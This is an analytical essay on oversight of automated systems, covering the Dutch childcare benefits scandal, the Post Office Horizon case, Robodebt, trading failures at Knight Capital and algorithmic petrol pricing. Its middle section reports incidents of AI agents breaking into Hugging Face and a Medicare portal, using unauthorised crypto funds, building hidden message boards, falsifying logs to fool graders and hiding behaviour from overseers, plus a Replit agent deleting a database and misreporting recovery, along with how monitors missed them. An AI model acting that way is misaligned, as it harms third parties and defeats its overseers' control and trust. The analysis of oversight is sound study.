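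An earlier parliamentary committee had concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the cabinet wrote of a "deep feeling of shame". The resignation affected the prime minister, Mark Rutte, only briefly. He led his party to victory in the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024.

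The number of people harmed by the scandal is uncertain. The government has recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. In June 2026, NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reported on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not really victims. If NRC is right, the official count is about twice the true number. Each of these parents received 30,000 euros or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), for a total of at least 600 million euros. Senior officials and politicians had again ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for the real victims.

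NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that the compensation budget for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was heading towards 12 billion euros and that State Secretary Palmen hoped to finish by the end of 2027. That date may slip after a court in The Hague held the state liable on 25 November 2026 for harm to the children of one victim. Three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), have since questioned the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

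### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon is accounting software that the Japanese company Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office from 1999. It calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the self-employed subpostmaster who ran it had to make up the difference.

Faults in the Horizon software created false shortfalls. In one case that the High Court examined in 2019, an operator was moving 8,000 pounds in cash to a smaller branch when the screen froze, and pressed Enter several times. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so the books showed 32,000 pounds instead of 8,000, a false shortfall of 24,000 pounds.

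The Post Office could bring criminal prosecutions itself, and English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. Most of that evidence was in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. Subpostmasters had nothing comparable to the payslips that Robodebt recipients who had kept them could use to prove the department wrong. Many also recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else was having trouble, which gave them no reason to look for one another.

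The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reported that around 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015. Others were not prosecuted but paid the supposed shortfalls with their own money, and some went bankrupt. Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide. He saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

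The trade magazine piece Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that Williams was satisfied that senior staff at the Post Office knew, or at least should have known, that Horizon could make errors. They had plenty of chances to find out. In 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that the Fujitsu engineer it relied on as an expert witness had not told courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office's directors could have reopened the convictions then, and the government, which owned the company, could have pressed them to. But the faults were not established until the High Court's ruling in 2019, and most of the convictions stood until an Act of Parliament quashed them together in 2024.

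Taxpayers have paid most of the compensation. The compensation schemes, some of which the government runs, had together paid more than 1.2 billion pounds to 9,100 people when the Post Office announced a January 2026 deadline for new claims to one of them, according to its *We apologise unreservedly*. In *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, Hyde (2026) criticises the claims process as slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office more than its lawyers. The inquiry also considered the process adversarial, and recommended that claimants receive what a civil court would award them. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) was part of the reply to the inquiry's proposals.

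Headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* indicate that Fujitsu's contribution was still unsettled in November 2026 and the police were focusing on 15 suspects. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that detectives were waiting for the inquiry's final report before recommending charges. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, gave up a royal honour after a television drama about the scandal in January 2024, 15 years after Computer Weekly's article.

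In all three countries, someone was eventually held accountable for the harm, which is more than one would expect from the argument about missing oversight. But the public, including the victims, paid most of the money. Most officials who had ignored the warnings did not go to prison, and many had left their posts before an inquiry began. A manager deciding whether to look into a complaint would have had little reason to fear an inquiry ten years away.

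### What happened to trust

The Royal Commission found that Robodebt "undermined trust in government and confidence in the social security system". Terry Flew, a professor of digital communication, quotes this finding in *The other cost of Robodebt* and argues that Robodebt also damaged trust in AI, automation and the media. He offers no survey figures to support this argument.

There is good evidence that people who went through the scheme lost trust. *Robodebt* (2022) quotes one of them telling a Senate committee, "I really lost my trust in the government." The person described being told by telephone that their circumstances had changed when they had not. The Dutch committee likewise reported that victims' trust in government had suffered badly, in some cases beyond repair. By O'Neill's standard, these people were right to withdraw their trust, at least until the authorities showed that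 they had changed.

The Australian public in general shows no sign of a collapse in trust. In the Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025), 62 per cent of people agreed that they could trust public services and 12 per cent disagreed. The share who agreed was up from 58 per cent a year earlier and level with the peak during the pandemic. Centrelink, which had sent out the Robodebt letters, was one of five services out of 15 whose ratings for trust, satisfaction or both rose by more than five points that year.

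People who said their trust had grown mentioned shorter waits, better websites and more helpful staff. Those whose trust had fallen often described a bad experience, such as waiting three months without income for a claim to be processed. These answers suggest that people judge public services largely by their own recent dealings with them, and most Australians had no dealings with Robodebt.

The survey is poorly suited to detecting the scheme's effect. It began in March 2019, more than two years after the first wave of bad publicity, so there is no earlier level to compare with. Victims were also a small share of the population. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* put their number at more than 500,000, in a country of about 21 million adults. Even if all of them had trusted public services before and none did afterwards, the national figure would have dropped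 by about two and a half points, which slightly longer queues at Centrelink could easily cause too.

The survey shows no sign that distrust spread widely from the victims to everyone else. Australians' trust in their federal government rose from 38 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023, according to OECD figures that the Australian Public Service Commission cites. The Royal Commission held its hearings and published its findings in the second half of that period. Knowles and Richards would expect this rise if exposing a failure shows people that the rules work. But Australians had also voted out the government responsible in May 2022, and trust often rises under a new government.

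Services Australia runs both Medicare and Centrelink, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether distrust spread between services. In 2025 Medicare was among the most trusted services in the country, and 79 per cent of its users were satisfied, compared with 65 per cent of Centrelink's. Longoni and colleagues found in their experiments that people generalise from one algorithm to another, but many people evidently distinguish between these two services. Unlike the participants in those experiments, they have had years of experience with each. Some of the gap would probably exist anyway, because Medicare mostly pays people back for doctors' bills while Centrelink decides whether they qualify for support.

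The Netherlands looks much more like a collapse. In the last quarter of 2022 only 25 per cent of people trusted the lower house of parliament, the lowest level since the series began in 2012, as Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low* reported. The quarterly figures make it difficult to blame this mainly on the benefits scandal:

| Quarter | Trust in parliament | Events |
|---|---|---|
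| Late 2019 | 38% | Before the pandemic |
| Spring 2020 | 58% | First lockdown |
| Late 2020 | 58% | Committee reports on the scandal in December |
| Early 2021 | 53% | The government resigns |
| Spring 2021 | 41% | Coalition talks stall |
| Late 2022 | 25% | Steep inflation and farmers' protests |

When the government resigned over the scandal, trust was still far higher than it had been before the pandemic. Much of the later drop was a return to normal. People tend to support their institutions more in an emergency, and the political scientist Dominik Schraff found in Dutch survey answers from the first lockdown that trust rose with the number of infections. Trust in parliament averaged 41 per cent in 2018 and 2019, so the end of the emergency could account for about 17 of the 33 points lost since the peak. Something else has to explain the other 16.

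The scandal may have contributed to that. The coalition talks of spring 2021 stalled after a photographer captured official notes about finding a "position elsewhere" for Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament who had helped expose the scandal. Some voters probably saw in the notes the same contempt for criticism that had prolonged the scandal. But inflation and the farmers' protests came in the same period, and the survey did not ask people for their reasons.

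Trust in other institutions is even harder to reconcile with a large effect from the scandal. Over 2022 as a whole, 77 per cent of people trusted the police and the same share trusted judges, while 30 per cent trusted parliament. Trust in the police and judges had risen slightly over the decade. Yet the inquiry had criticised the administrative courts almost as severely as parliament. If the scandal had caused the fall, trust in judges should have fallen too, unless people had not followed the details or were thinking of criminal courts when they answered.

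Neither country's figures meet the test for trust collapse set out at the start, because neither survey recorded whether people stopped using services that worked. Many could not have stopped, because they needed the money. The surveys also had no questions about automation, so they cannot show whether people blamed the software or the governments that used it.

### What carries over to modern AI

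Robodebt officials knew how the averaging worked and had advice that it was probably unlawful before the first letter went out. This makes Robodebt a poor example for the argument about missing oversight, which begins with organisations that cannot monitor what their systems do. More monitoring would mostly have added to the warnings that officials were already ignoring. Oversight failed because those with the power to stop and correct the system were unwilling to use it. None of the three systems was runaway automation in the sense of being beyond anyone's power to stop. The government dropped averaging within about two months after the Solicitor-General advised against it in September 2019.

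Some of the causes would be the same with any technology. An automated process makes it easy to accuse people and leaves each of them to prove their innocence. Robodebt went from 20,000 careful reviews a year to 20,000 notices a week, about 50 times as many, and the number of people able to answer questions did not keep pace. An organisation that used a language model to draft the accusations could increase the number again at almost no cost. If it had already budgeted for the expected savings, it would also have the same motive to ignore complaints.

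The Ombudsman failed even though he had a legal mandate and asked a sensible question, because he depended on the department for the documents that would have answered it. A regulator that checks an AI company's work by reading the company's own summaries is in a similar position.

Modern AI models make a different kind of error, however. Robodebt divided one number by another, and a critic could show by hand that this was wrong. The error was also the same for everyone, which helped hundreds of thousands of people to bring a single lawsuit. A modern AI model contains no single rule that outsiders can read and refute. It may treat most people correctly and a few badly, for reasons that differ from case to case, and each of those few may conclude that the fault is theirs. Horizon is the closest precedent, because its faults were intermittent and the accused could not see the records. These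 features probably help explain why the wrongful prosecutions continued about four times as long as Robodebt did.

Modern AI might also have avoided some of the harm. A system that could read payslips and write to employers could have done much of what the department's staff did before 2015, with little need to average people's income. But a government determined to save 1.7 billion dollars might still have instructed it not to request payslips or contact employers.

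Politics affects which disasters receive an inquiry. Australia's Labor Party promised the Robodebt Royal Commission during an election campaign, then set it up to examine a scheme its opponents had run. The documents support the Commission's account of what officials knew, but the anti-corruption agency cleared four of the six people the Commission had referred to it, which is a reason for caution about blaming individuals.

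The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations. It recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when a machine is involved in a decision, give them a clear way to challenge the result, and publish the agencies' rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Such scrutiny would very likely have stopped Robodebt. Experts examining a machine-learning model would learn more from running thousands of test cases through it, such as pairs of applicants who differ only in nationality, than from reading its published code. The Commission also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. An auditor of AI systems would need both the power to audit and a legal duty on officials to help, because even good tests are of little use if the agency can choose which version of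 the system the auditor sees.

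## Incident reports on AI agents acting unmonitored

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had repeatedly gone beyond their instructions, often for weeks before its staff found out. In many of these cases nobody was watching, so they fit the argument about missing oversight more closely than Robodebt, whose officials understood their system and ignored advice that it was probably unlawful. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which decided what to publish.

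### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many had tasks that no model had ever solved, and they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report give this sequence:

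| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server, which became an unapproved message board | None |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules | The board stayed in use |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents in the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
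| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the server | Security staff took it offline and repaired it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents built a new message board and got back onto the internet | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
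| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests, made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

Misjudgement and poor communication, rather than a lack of monitoring, explain what happened after the June alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff who investigated the alert found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network. They knew this two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and could have stopped the run, but they misjudged the danger. In July, the leaders who handled the crash did not realise that agents were communicating, because the company had not passed on what another team had seen in May.

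### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had software that flags signs of misconduct in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. The company ran this software on many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. It estimates that the version it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

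The estimate is good evidence that the warning signs existed and that software could recognise them. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized".

The estimate is weaker evidence that monitoring would have prevented the breach. For its review of the incident, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to adjust a monitor to catch more of this kind of behaviour. If the monitor in the estimate was adjusted in the same way, it benefited from information that was not available in July. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate. A monitor that wrongly flagged one agent in 1,000 would produce 30 false alarms in a test with 30,000 agents, and staff might start to dismiss alerts. Even a correct alert would have prevented the breach only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June.

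When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the breach, it explained that it had left off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full hacking ability. That is a fair reason to remove safeguards that block the model, but it does not justify leaving the test unwatched, because a monitor that only alerts staff would not stop a model from showing what it can do.

After the breach, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. The models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold, though OpenAI doesn't report the typical reduction. The most useful evidence for the argument would compare one system with and without oversight, and this test comes close. But the ChatGPT setup mainly instructs the model to stay within bounds, so the result is little evidence of the effect of having people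 watch it.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the test launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

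Some agents that found the board refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". The monitors were off, so no person saw these objections in time to act. During the main phase of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board joined in.

Even light sampling would probably have exposed behaviour this common. If the test launched 40,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board made up 3 per cent, and a reviewer who read 100 random transcripts would have found three of theirs on average, with only a 5 per cent chance of finding none. The same sample would have been much less likely to catch the problem on the first evening, when only about 50 agents had found the board.

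Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and many agents looked for ways to falsify theirs. They were apparently trying to fool the software that scored the test, not OpenAI's staff. About 7 per cent of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements may be true if they concern different logs, but neither would be very reassuring if agents became better at falsifying records.

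The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. But they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the company's own account is the main source on why staff let the June run continue.

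*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who objects that the investigators' access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". The Ombudsman who investigated Robodebt had a similar problem, but he had a legal mandate.

### The Medicare portal

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal did less damage than the Hugging Face attack but took longer to come to light. Information Age drew its timeline of the breach from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. The company took at least another 29 days to email the Australian government.

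Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* that an OpenAI spokesperson explained the delay by saying the company had not known of the breach. That explains the delay up to August but not the month after. More monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but shortening the second required a rule about whom to tell and how quickly.

The Australian government was slow too. Its staff left OpenAI's email unread for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the security flaw after five days, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it after nine. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public 97 days after the breach, speaking from New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

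Australia's security agencies had not detected the agent. According to ABC News, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave it a technical briefing on 22 September. The government depended on the company responsible for the breach to explain it, much as the accused subpostmasters depended on records that Fujitsu and the Post Office held. OpenAI appears to have had good records, and it volunteered them.

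### Cases that outsiders found

OpenAI's agents also used DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits, trading tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour from people. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to continue.

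The public learned of this case through two outside researchers, not a monitoring system. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, reports that they found it by searching the web. Their group, the Nightingale Collective, also noticed that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI had viewed the site. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's employees had probably found out and shut the agents down.

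If so, OpenAI could control its agents but did not tell anyone that it had needed to. On 28 July, the company said it knew of no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face attack. That may have been true, since posting on an open wiki is less serious than breaking into a company, but the public still did not know about the wiki case. OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. Employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them.

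OpenAI also disclosed more to some authorities than to others. The European Commission, whose rules can require incident reports, confirmed that it had received one about the wiki but would not say when. In the United States, where no law required disclosure, Congressman Pat Ryan complained that OpenAI had refused to tell him and a colleague whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face one.

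Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers later found more sites, and Fortune (2026) reported agent activity on another 12 sites. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, points out that Wikimedia discovered the activity itself.

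Outsiders can provide some oversight when agents leave traces in public. Their discoveries also fit the claim that when a failure stays hidden for a long time, someone other than the company responsible reveals it. Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that such exposure damages trust more than an admission would, but only surveys can show whether the public reacted to OpenAI this way.

### The nineteen published cases

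By 16 October, OpenAI had described 19 incidents on a public page. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most took place in May or June, with the earliest in January and the latest on 6 October. The company learned of many of them only months later. In September, for example, it found out that an agent in a test on 26 June had spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

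Another agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. The automated grader did not consistently treat this as a problem and marked some of the responses correct. Models learn from such scores. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing off-limits systems, and that both behaviors became more common during training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

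Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi had warned of a loop in which weak oversight trains worse behaviour into the next version. The mechanism here is much the same, although they worried about tired people approving an agent's work and OpenAI's graders were software. OpenAI says only that these rewards may have contributed to the attack, and it has not shown how the model would have behaved without them.

The cases may be concentrated in May and June because the agents behaved worse in those months, or because OpenAI searched them more thoroughly as the months before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI published the October incident within ten days, but this may not mean it has become faster at finding incidents. A list from mid-October can include only the October incidents that the company found quickly, and any others would appear later.

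### How common such behaviour is

Two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is one of the few sources to report both the number of incidents and the number of runs. It put agents from Anthropic and OpenAI through a fictional hacking exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs, or about one in 12, the agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions. In the worst case, an agent created false online identities to persuade a person to approve malicious code. The institute found no real-world harm. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that Anthropic's model took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's took two, but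 that comparison means little without the number of runs for each model.

OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions" of runs. If its 19 published cases were all that such a review could find, that would be fewer than one per 100 million runs. That rate is millions of times lower than the institute's, and neither is a reliable guide to ordinary use. The institute tested hacking, which gives an agent more opportunity and reason to overstep its limits. OpenAI's total probably includes huge numbers of short exercises in which an agent had access to almost nothing. A single published case can also involve hundreds of agents, and OpenAI has not claimed to publish every case it finds.

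Incident databases have a more severe form of the same defect, because they collect reports of failures but don't count successful runs. If a database lists twice as many incidents this year as last, agents may have become less reliable, or people may have used them ten times as much while the failure rate fell by four-fifths.

Databases also miss incidents that nobody reports. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators, who says companies feel more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than those that stay inside their own systems. The known cases may therefore be "the tip of the iceberg". A database built from news reports would also leave out much of the evidence that oversight works, because an episode is unlikely to become news if a monitor stops the agent within a minute.

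Incident reports can get even basic facts such as dates wrong. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to summarise news reports. Its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the wiki case to May 2023, years too early. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried dates the Medicare breach to 18 July, a month too late. Such errors could badly mislead anyone calculating how long failures stay hidden.

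### Agents in real use

Most of the known incidents happened while companies were training or testing models, not while customers were using them. The conditions were also unusual. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. An assistant with product safeguards and an achievable task has much less reason to look for a way around the rules.

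But the agents entered real systems, and neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had agreed to take part in a test. The incidents show that a company can cause harm even with a model it never sells.

In August 2026, an AI assistant in ordinary use altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had approved neither action, according to ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency.

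The harm was tiny, but it affected someone who had not chosen to use the agent and might never have learned why they lost their place. Users have little incentive to check for that kind of harm. ASD advises people to restrict agents to low-risk tasks and to approve the agents' actions, but most people would have considered booking a gym class low-risk.

A coding agent made by Replit did more damage in July 2025, when it deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly told him he could not recover the data. Lemkin was using the agent himself, so he discovered the loss quickly, restored the data and complained in public. Products can be easier to oversee than internal tests, because a customer who loses something will usually say so. This does not help when the loss falls on someone other than the customer, as it did at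 the gym.

OpenAI now monitors some customers' agents as well. *Misalignment monitoring* describes software that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The software doesn't pause each action for review, so some harm may be done before it stops the conversation, and OpenAI warns that it can miss problems. The company recommends that people still approve consequential actions, which brings back the problem of reviewers who stop paying attention.

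Two cases in everyday use do not establish a rate either. They show that agents sometimes exceed their instructions outside a laboratory, but the incidents that were larger and stayed hidden longer all occurred in testing.

### What OpenAI changed

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused one type of training for the models it planned to release and moved staff to safety and security. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that training of Astra, the company's next flagship model, had stopped for two weeks and that a larger run remained on hold. "I think it is a good time to slow down," Altman said.

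Critch and Christiano expected competition to make that kind of restraint difficult. The pause is some evidence against them, since OpenAI reported significant costs and delays while its rivals kept working. But the pause was short, and OpenAI was already releasing Astra in early September.

The company also required reasoning monitors on training and tests in which its more capable models can use tools. By October it had extended monitoring to all tests and to all training of the type it had paused. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June because staff no longer decide whether suspicious behaviour looks dangerous enough to justify a pause. OpenAI is also working on ways to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

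In September OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing incidents, along with six reports. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, points out that the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold cases. The reports are frank, however. One describes an unreleased version of Astra that 27 times left itself notes about not being subservient to people. Another describes a model whose notes included instructions to hide its mistakes.

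There are reasons to doubt how well the wider monitoring will work. Nolan reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misconduct than its predecessor's. METR announced in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had been invited to attack OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses in three weeks.

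AI models that check other models can also misbehave. Forlini reports that in the 6 October incident, a model that OpenAI uses as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its test findings. A grader scores work and does not raise alarms, but the case shows that an organisation using one AI model to check another has to watch both.

### Late control or runaway automation

None of the OpenAI incidents was clearly runaway automation, because the company could still stop its agents, although late, and answer for them. Staff began stopping the hacking tests on the day of the July alert. Four days later, they reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, though they found one more copy in use on 29 July. OpenAI corrected its procedures and explained itself publicly, and it now faces official investigations, including a subpoena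 from Alabama's attorney general.

The difference was smaller for the people affected. The wiki's moderators deleted pages, but the agents carried on. The moderators could not switch the agents off and could only guess from account names that OpenAI was behind them. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems, but it has a security team, which most websites lack.

OpenAI's control was also less secure than the outcome suggests. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios, these included credentials from the security monitoring tool. The alert came that same day, but if the agents had disabled the tool before then, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice them.

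Speed is the weakest point. The agents took about three days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face, and OpenAI then took eight days to notice. If an alert comes, a company that can stop its agents within half an hour of it has far better control than OpenAI had in July.

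## Measured effects in trading, pricing, hiring and publishing

Stock exchanges, petrol stations and job websites record every transaction, including those in which nothing went wrong, so their data can show how common an effect is, which a list of incidents cannot. The data show that automated decisions spent money nobody had meant to spend in share trading, and raised prices without any agreement to do so in petrol retailing. In hiring, software security and science, AI made convincing messages so easy to write that recipients had to change how they read them.

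### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

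The old code split a large customer order into small ones and sent them to exchanges until a counter showed that the customer had all the shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not test whether the old code still worked. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on the old code. When orders with that switch reached the eighth server, the old code started sending small orders, and the counter no longer stopped it.

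While processing 212 customer orders, the faulty code made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 75 of the stocks, its trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and helped move the price by more than 5 per cent, so other investors paid too much or too little.

Knight had warnings from 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, when its system sent staff the first of 97 e-mails that named the old code. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once the market opened, senior staff saw shares accumulating in an account with a limit of 2 million dollars. But the limit was not connected to any control that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. While trying to fix the problem, staff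 removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers malfunction as well.

More monitoring would have helped only if it had led to a faster stop. Staff were looking at the right screen, but they had no instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system. Even OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert would have been too long, because Knight's software, at its average rate, made two-thirds of its unwanted trades in that time.

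### Limits on automated trading

Knight broke a rule that has, since 2011, required American brokers to run automatic controls that block erroneous orders before they reach an exchange and stop a firm's orders once it passes a preset financial limit. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error nobody noticed, it confirmed only that the firm had "processes" for complying.

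Knight paid a 12 million dollar penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what the firm had already lost, and the loss probably frightened other brokers more. The precautions that the SEC thought could have prevented the loss were cheap, and included having a second technician check the installation.

Regulators later added other limits. Since 2013, American exchanges have paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a set band around its recent average. These bands mainly protect other investors, unlike the broker's own limits, which protect the broker. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

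Such controls can limit the damage from a mistake even when they are flawed, as they did at Citigroup in London in May 2022. A trader who meant to sell 58 million dollars of shares accidentally created an order for 444 billion. The bank's controls blocked 255 billion of it and let the rest through to a selling program, which sold 1.4 billion, less than 1 per cent of the order, before the trader cancelled. European share prices fell briefly, and British regulators later fined the bank about 62 million pounds for failings in its controls.

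This is good evidence that people can contain fast automation, although trading is an unusually easy place to do it because every order has a size and a price and must pass through a broker and an exchange that can refuse it. A numerical limit may not catch an AI agent that opens a file it shouldn't. But such limits could have caught some of the incidents OpenAI disclosed. For example, a simple cap on edits would have stopped its agents from taking over the German wiki.

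### Petrol prices in Germany

Knight Capital could see within minutes that something was wrong, but drivers who pay two cents a litre too much may never find out, because they cannot tell whether the cause is software, tax or the price of oil.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations had bought it, but stations must report every price change to the authorities. The researchers therefore looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly in ways typical of software, such as responding faster to a rival. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available, which makes it fairly convincing that these stations had adopted it, though the method must misclassify some stations.

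Stations that buy software may also differ from those that do not. An owner might invest because a competitor is about to close, in which case profits would have risen without the software. The researchers therefore used adoption by a station's brand to predict adoption by the station, since a head office's decision depends little on conditions at any one station.

Assad, Clark and colleagues found that pricing software raised fuel stations' margins, the gap between what a station charges and what its fuel costs, but only where the station had local competitors. Their 2021 working paper reported that where there were exactly two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. A widely quoted 2020 draft put that increase at 28 per cent, but the figure predates the revisions for publication.

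Stations without competitors did not gain, though they should have if the software simply predicted demand better. This suggests that the extra profit came from how the programs responded to one another. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), conclude in a summary of the study that the software may have weakened competition.

This could have happened without any agreement between station owners. Suppose two stations each sell 10,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, earning 1,000 euros. One cuts its price by 2 cents. Until the other responds, it sells 15,000 litres a day and earns 1,200 euros. Once the other matches the cut, each sells 10,000 litres at a margin of 8 cents and earns 800 euros. After a day of this, both return to the old price. If the rival takes two days to respond, the station that cut its price gains 400 euros and then loses 200. If the rival's software responds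 within minutes, the station gains almost nothing and still loses 200. If both stations use programs that learn from experience, both programs will stop cutting prices.

Clark and Ershov also discuss the less innocent possibility that competitors who use the same software supplier coordinate through it. Researchers cannot easily distinguish the two possibilities from price data alone.

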